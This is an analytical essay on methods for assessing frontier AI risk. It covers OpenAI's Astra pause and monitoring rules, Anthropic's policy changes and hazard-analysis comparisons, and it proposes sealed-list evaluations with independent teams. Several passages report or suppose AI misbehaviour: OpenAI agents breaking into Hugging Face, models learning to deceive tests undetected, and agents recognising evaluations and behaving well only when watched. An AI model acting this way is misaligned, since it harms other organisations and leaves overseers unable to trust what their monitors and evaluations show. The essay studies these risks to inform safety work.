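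A trend in test results can become unreliable before the test itself does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had charted how quickly AI systems were improving at cyber tasks. Its May 2026 results showed that newer models had overtaken that trend within months. Anyone who had used the old trend to schedule a control would have had less time than planned. The remedy is to recalculate the lead time after every major release and to keep a simpler version of each control that staff can put in place early.

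### OpenAI's response to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

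"Cannot rule out" is a good trigger. Campos and colleagues had recommended estimating the upper limit of what a model can do, so that it doesn't cross a threshold unnoticed, and OpenAI in effect acted on such an estimate. OpenAI did not conclude that the model met the Critical threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). If it had waited for that conclusion, the paused work could have continued for another 25 days without the stricter controls.

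The threshold worked less well for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack in July without Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so models below the threshold had already broken into another company. OpenAI was responding to this harm as well as to a warning when it slowed development, since it named both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the wider measures it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). These included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

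A control indicator might have given the earlier warning. Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. The share of tool-using runs that are monitored is easy to measure, and someone could have set a threshold for it without knowing what the next model could do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that later tests led OpenAI to believe the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI already had adequate controls but was not using them where they were needed.

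OpenAI's new monitoring rules specify the response much more closely. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something of concern. When a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is therefore the default, so an undecided team can't prolong the danger by continuing to investigate. If staff meet both targets, the delay after detection is limited to about an hour, whereas OpenAI took weeks to find and report the Medicare breach. The August announcement sets out these targets but gives no figures on how often OpenAI's teams meet them.

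These measures have significant drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. According to Axios, it also acknowledges that restricting Astra's cyber abilities will prevent some legitimate work by network defenders. A company that set its thresholds low enough to avoid every miss would face these drawbacks much more often.

By November, OpenAI relied less on somebody raising an alarm. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such a review delays a model when a test result is missing, whereas a process that relies on alarms lets the model through if nobody has set one up. The reviewers still work for OpenAI, although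 a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

### Commitments and competitors

An agreed response can change if the agreement is revised. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it rewrote in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

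A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful developer may create the same danger at nearly the same time. But the response now also depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which is hard for outsiders to check and which the company has an interest in judging small. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut testing.

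Companies can still slow down without a binding promise. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". Two voluntary delays in one year are evidence that competition doesn't make pausing impossible. They don't show what either company would do if it risked losing the lead by delaying.

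OpenAI wants companies to adopt common thresholds so that caution is less of a competitive disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability levels. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. At the first level, the criteria for continuing would focus on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The proposal has the same form as Campos and colleagues' if–then pairs, with perplexity as the risk indicator and monitorability as the control indicator.

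Monitorability is a sensible choice, because several other controls depend on it. Perplexity is a weaker one. Unlike with METR's tasks, a model can't reach the top of the scale by solving everything in a fixed set. But perplexity is only distantly related to harm, and Touzet and colleagues' objection to treating capability scores as estimates of risk applies especially strongly to it. Two models with the same perplexity could have very different access to outside systems. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An independent tester who ran the same unpublished texts through every company's models could solve the verification problem and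 perhaps make the values easier to compare. The tester would still need other evaluations to detect a model that had become more dangerous by reasoning for longer.

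## How well the methods work

A warning indicator can be no better than the diagram it is based on. If the company's fault tree leaves out a route to the supplier's server, staff may monitor the wrong connections. A manager deciding whether to use these methods would want to know whether they find causes that people otherwise miss, whether another team would reach the same result, and whether they lead to better decisions.

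Most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as transport, hospitals and nuclear power, because there was little early research on advanced AI. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) searched three databases in August 2020 for journal articles on the risks of AI at or above human level, and included 16. Eight were philosophical discussions and five used some form of modelling, including Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Five models are too few to compare methods, though the search missed part of the field because it left out preprints and conference papers.

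### Finding causes that people miss

The developers of STPA claim that analysts find more problems with it than with older techniques. Leveson and colleagues compared it with a standard aviation safety process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. They reported that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Kim, in slides on subsea equipment, reports a similar result from Japan's space agency, where STPA identified everything in a spacecraft's fault tree, plus additional design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. Teikari, who reviewed four methods for VTT in 2014, claims only that STPA has exposed faults in some systems that traditional methods had ignored.

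These are case studies, in which an analyst trying the new method may already know what the old one produced. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) avoided this problem in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven and had each group use fault trees, STPA, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst lists how each component could fail and traces the effects upwards.

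Each group applied each technique to a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, or equipment that warns pilots of a collision. Every technique was used on every system once. After two hours of training on a technique, each group had two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

| Technique | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time in minutes | Percentage points of the first column per 100 minutes |
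|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 30% | 88 | 26 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 | 35 |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 | 38 |

STPA produced the longest lists and covered the most types of requirement. It also took the longest, and its lead over FMEA shrinks from 36% to 10% after adjusting for time. But the students had nearly used up their two hours, so they might have found more with STPA if they had continued.

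The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", measures how much the students wrote with each technique, not the share of real requirements that the technique caught. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, but they would add up to more if two techniques had produced the same requirement and the total had counted it once. Either the techniques had no requirements in common, which is hard to believe when all three were applied to the same brakes, or the total counts shared requirements repeatedly. The column therefore doesn't show how much each technique found that the others missed. The experiment also produced only nine lists, three for each technique, and few of the students had any background in safety analysis.

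Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, matched the hazards themselves. One of them analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with STPA, and another analysed the same system with FMEA. The STPA list had 22 hazards, of which 11 matched something on the other list. The FMEA list had 21, of which 8 had no match. (The paper's diagram shows 9 hazards unique to STPA instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA ones.)

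The unmatched hazards differed somewhat in kind. Six of the eight from FMEA involved component failures. None of the eight involved interactions between components, but two of the eleven from STPA did. STPA also led to more detailed causes, such as delayed signals. This suggests that STPA finds different causes, rather than everything the older methods find and more. But only one analyst used each method, and two people using the same method might have differed as much.

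Two overlapping lists also give a rough idea of what both analysts missed, by a calculation that biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Merging the matching entries leaves 30 distinct hazards. STPA accounts for 22 of them, FMEA for 19, and both for 11. The STPA analyst therefore found 11 of the 19 hazards on the other list, or 58%. If that analyst also found 58% of all the hazards there are, the total is

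N = 22 × 19/11 = 38,

and eight hazards are on neither list.

Sulaman and colleagues did not make this calculation. It assumes that the lists are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find, but obvious hazards tend to end up on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The calculation also can't reveal a category of hazards that both analysts overlooked. Neither list contained a hazard from human error, for example. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but its first response to danger is to warn a driver, who may ignore the warning.

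Other comparisons also favour STPA, including *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, which rates it above functional hazard analysis for systems that depend heavily on software. Mylius's AI example also supports STPA, but does not compare it with another systematic method. A company that can afford two analyses would probably gain more from using two different methods than from using its preferred method twice.

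### Agreement between analysts

Analysts using FMEA usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a priority number. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes how staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures on scales from 1 to 10. For 17 of the failures, their scores differed by more than 5 points on at least one scale. A difference that large can change which failures get priority. For example, a failure with a severity of 9 and a likelihood of 4 has a priority number of 108 if its detection score is 3, and 324 if it is 9.

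The staff then met to discuss the disputed scores and settled on final ones. They also removed two failures from the list and added four, so discussing their disagreements improved both the scores and the list.

Analysts may not even reproduce their own earlier analyses. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) tested how closely they did so using STPA and two other methods that examine whole systems, and how well their results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. If people don't closely reproduce their own results, a company should expect at least as much variation between teams.

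McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, gave four analysts one method each and scored their results against a benchmark. The analyst using STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. Because only one analyst used each method, the result could reflect differences between the analysts rather than the methods. The benchmark was also another analysis rather than a record of accidents, so if an analyst found a real risk that was missing from it, that finding would count as a false alarm.

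Pooling several people's analyses helps. Dallat, Salmon and Goode conclude in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that their method achieved high validity when they combined the participants' analyses. This is expected if people miss different hazards. If three analysts each find half of the hazards independently, their combined list contains about 88% of them (1 − 0.5³). The combined list also includes everyone's mistakes, so somebody has to check it.

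Disagreement is therefore less of a problem for finding causes than for estimating risk. The company can merge three teams' lists of routes to the supplier's server, but not their conflicting answers to whether the yearly chance of a long intrusion is below 0.01. A promise to stay below that limit means little if the answer depends on which team did the analysis. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* describes the lack of evidence on reliability and validity as a long-standing problem for systems methods, so AI developers who borrow these methods will face it too.

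### The Reactor Safety Study

Fault trees have been tested for much longer. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used them, together with event trees, to estimate the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

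Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. The Reactor Safety Study had already named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis's group had complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. The study's ranking of causes therefore proved more useful than the rest of it, since regulators could have acted on the ranking without trusting the probabilities.

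The later record also suggests that the central estimate was optimistic. By early 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, over which the study's rate predicts 0.7 core melts. At least five had occurred by the end of that March, three of them at Fukushima. The comparison is loose because the study covered American reactors of two designs. But the three Fukushima melts followed a single tsunami, and an estimate that treated the reactors as independent would have made three melts together seem almost impossible.

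The study used years of operating data on well-understood components. An AI company that builds a fault tree has less data and understands its system less well, so its probabilities are likely to be less accurate, though its list of causes may still be useful.

### Whether decisions improve

*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed the use of FMEA for six months in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff completed analyses of eight of the 19 topics they proposed. Seven of the others failed because the participants had no time, three because the person responsible saw no need, and one because the unit was interested but could not identify a suitable process. The person in charge of the unit or process always decided whether to go ahead, so a manager could avoid an unwelcome analysis by declining it.

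A finished analysis can also produce the wrong priorities. At the radiotherapy centre, choosing breathing coaching for a patient who didn't need it received a priority number of 400, while overriding a failed dose check received 360. The first mistake had a severity score of 5 and the second had 9. Managers who worked down the list would have dealt with the less serious mistake first. Because the scores are multiplied, a high likelihood score can make up for a low severity score, which is a poor rule when the aim is to prevent catastrophes.

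Intelligence analysis is a closer parallel to AI risk, because analysts also have to judge unfamiliar threats from incomplete evidence. Many analysts use structured techniques that force them to consider alternatives. In 2016, Artner, Girven and Bruce reported for the research organisation RAND that American agencies did not systematically evaluate whether these techniques worked. In their own pilot review, reports that used the techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications. This breadth is useful, but it doesn't necessarily make a report more accurate about which outcome will happen.

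For their 2018 paper *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami trained some analysts in the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which an analyst checks each piece of evidence against every explanation. They then compared them with untrained colleagues on a problem that had a correct answer. The trained analysts were better at assessing which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, then averaging them across analysts, worked much better and reduced the error by 61%.

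In 2023, Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis, though they thought it might improve forecasts by making them consistent. The 2018 experiment supports that argument indirectly, since it shows that enforcing consistency can help when people judge probabilities. It doesn't show that experts can estimate how the events in each of 90 pairs affect one another. As with the Delphi technique, most of the gain may come from carefully combining several people's answers.

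Google's trial is still the best evidence that STPA can improve decisions, but Google judged its value only in hindsight. A stronger study would have recorded in advance which kinds of incident the engineers expected to prevent.

### Legal requirements and published practice

Lawmakers have begun to ask for this kind of analysis without saying how to do it. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 3.3 calls for "systemic risk modelling" with state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. A developer could therefore submit either a short scenario or a detailed Bayesian network and claim to have complied.

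According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments and the measures they take. A threshold in deaths and dollars is closer to risk than a capability score is, but each developer still chooses how to work out the steps from its model to that harm. Two developers could therefore publish very different estimates for similar models, and a regulator would have trouble telling whether the models or the methods caused the difference.

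Developers have not settled on a method in their published frameworks either. Mylius found in September 2025 that the frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way to identify hazards. A company may well do more internally than it publishes. Anthropic's pilot report that October went further than a list of thresholds. It examined several routes by which a model might sabotage the company's work, argued why each was unlikely to lead to catastrophe, and judged the overall risk very low but not completely negligible. Outsiders can challenge each step of this causal analysis, but they can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million.

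### MIRI's objection

Two essays from 2025 question whether such analysis could justify building frontier AI at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published both as their authors' own views.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares AI development to walking through a minefield, where developers have to avoid the mines they can detect and allow for the ones they can't. The paper reviews five companies' frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and finds that they dealt mainly with dangers somebody had already thought of. None stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions.

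Collman and colleagues' clearest example comes from Anthropic's 2025 policy. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the capability was not yet well enough understood, but it also promised a compelling case that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. The researchers object that these positions conflict, since not understanding a danger is no reason to think it small. They are right, although Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and the wording may no longer apply.

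They want developers to estimate the total risk, including the chance of having failed to anticipate or detect a dangerous capability, and to stop when that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They accept that the numbers would be guesses, but wide ranges would accurately reflect how little anyone understands these systems. They also suspect that companies avoid such estimates because the results would show that continued scaling is reckless. This suspicion is hard to test, because a company with no reliable way to produce the estimate would also publish nothing.

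In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor writes that traditional methods "mostly fail" for the long-term effects of AI smarter than people. Safety engineers usually have years of data and detailed causal models of the process they assess, while AI companies have benchmarks.

The engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. If developers train a model to pass tests for deception, they may teach it to deceive without being caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. In the company's fault tree, the true chance that the monitor misses the agent would rise, while the estimate from staged intrusions would stay as low as before.

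The engineer then makes a rough estimate, starting from a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research might reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, that leaves a risk of between 0.005% and 0.05%. Even the lower figure is about 17 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first nuclear test, when he decided to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than three in a million. The engineer didn't derive the reductions from a causal diagram, so a reader who disagrees with them can't trace the disagreement to a specific step.

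Jackson and colleagues concede that nobody can yet check a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat its purpose. But they argue that building the model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and the steps on which a threat depends. For example, the company's bow-tie diagram showed that a test machine had no controls.

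This is a good reason to draw the diagram, but it doesn't answer Collman and colleagues' main point. Although finding a gap gives the company something to fix, finding no further gaps doesn't show that the agent is safe, particularly if the people who designed the safeguards also drew the diagram. Developers can therefore be much more confident using these methods to justify adding a control or stopping a project than to justify going ahead.

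### A test with independent teams

Researchers could measure at least part of what the diagrams miss. Before an evaluation of an AI agent, several teams would analyse the same system using the same documents and the same number of hours. Some teams would use STPA, others fault trees, and others ordinary discussion. Each would submit a ranked list of ways the agent could cause harm, and the organisers would keep the lists sealed until the evaluation ended.

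Separate evaluators who had not seen the lists would then try to make the system fail, and judges who didn't know which team had written which list would match the lists to the failures. This kind of test is easier to do for AI than for nuclear power, because a company can run copies of an agent in a contained environment as often as its budget allows, while nobody can run a reactor to destruction hundreds of times.

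Suppose the evaluators find 20 distinct failures at the company, with illustrative results as follows.

| Team's method | Items on the list | Failures that the list predicted | Share of the 20 failures | Share of the list that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 30 | 8 | 40% | 27% |
| STPA | 60 | 12 | 60% | 20% |

The STPA team predicted more failures but gave managers twice as much to read. The organisers could also score only the first 30 items on each list to make the comparison fair. They shouldn't count every item that didn't occur as a false alarm, because the evaluators may not have triggered it.

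Using one team per method would repeat the weakness of the earlier comparisons. With three teams using STPA and three holding a discussion, the STPA teams would take the top three places by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three teams fill those places. With four teams each, the chance falls to one in 70. The organisers could also merge the lists from teams using the same method to see whether a second or third team adds much.

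The organisers could test whether decisions improve by giving each list to a different group of managers, all with the same repair budget. Each group would fix its own copy of the system, and the evaluators would attack all the copies again. A method that produced an impressive list but left managers unsure what to fix would do badly in this round.

The failures that no team predicted would be the most informative result. If 20 failures occurred and the combined lists contained 15 of them, the teams would have missed a quarter, which would give Collman and colleagues a first measurement of how often developers fail to anticipate a danger. That figure would apply only to failures an evaluation can produce within a few weeks. It would probably understate how often teams miss gradual changes, such as reviewers coming to trust the agent, and failures that stay hidden because the agent recognises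 the test and behaves well. The organisers could cover some of the gradual changes by keeping the lists sealed for a year and scoring them again against the company's own incident reports.
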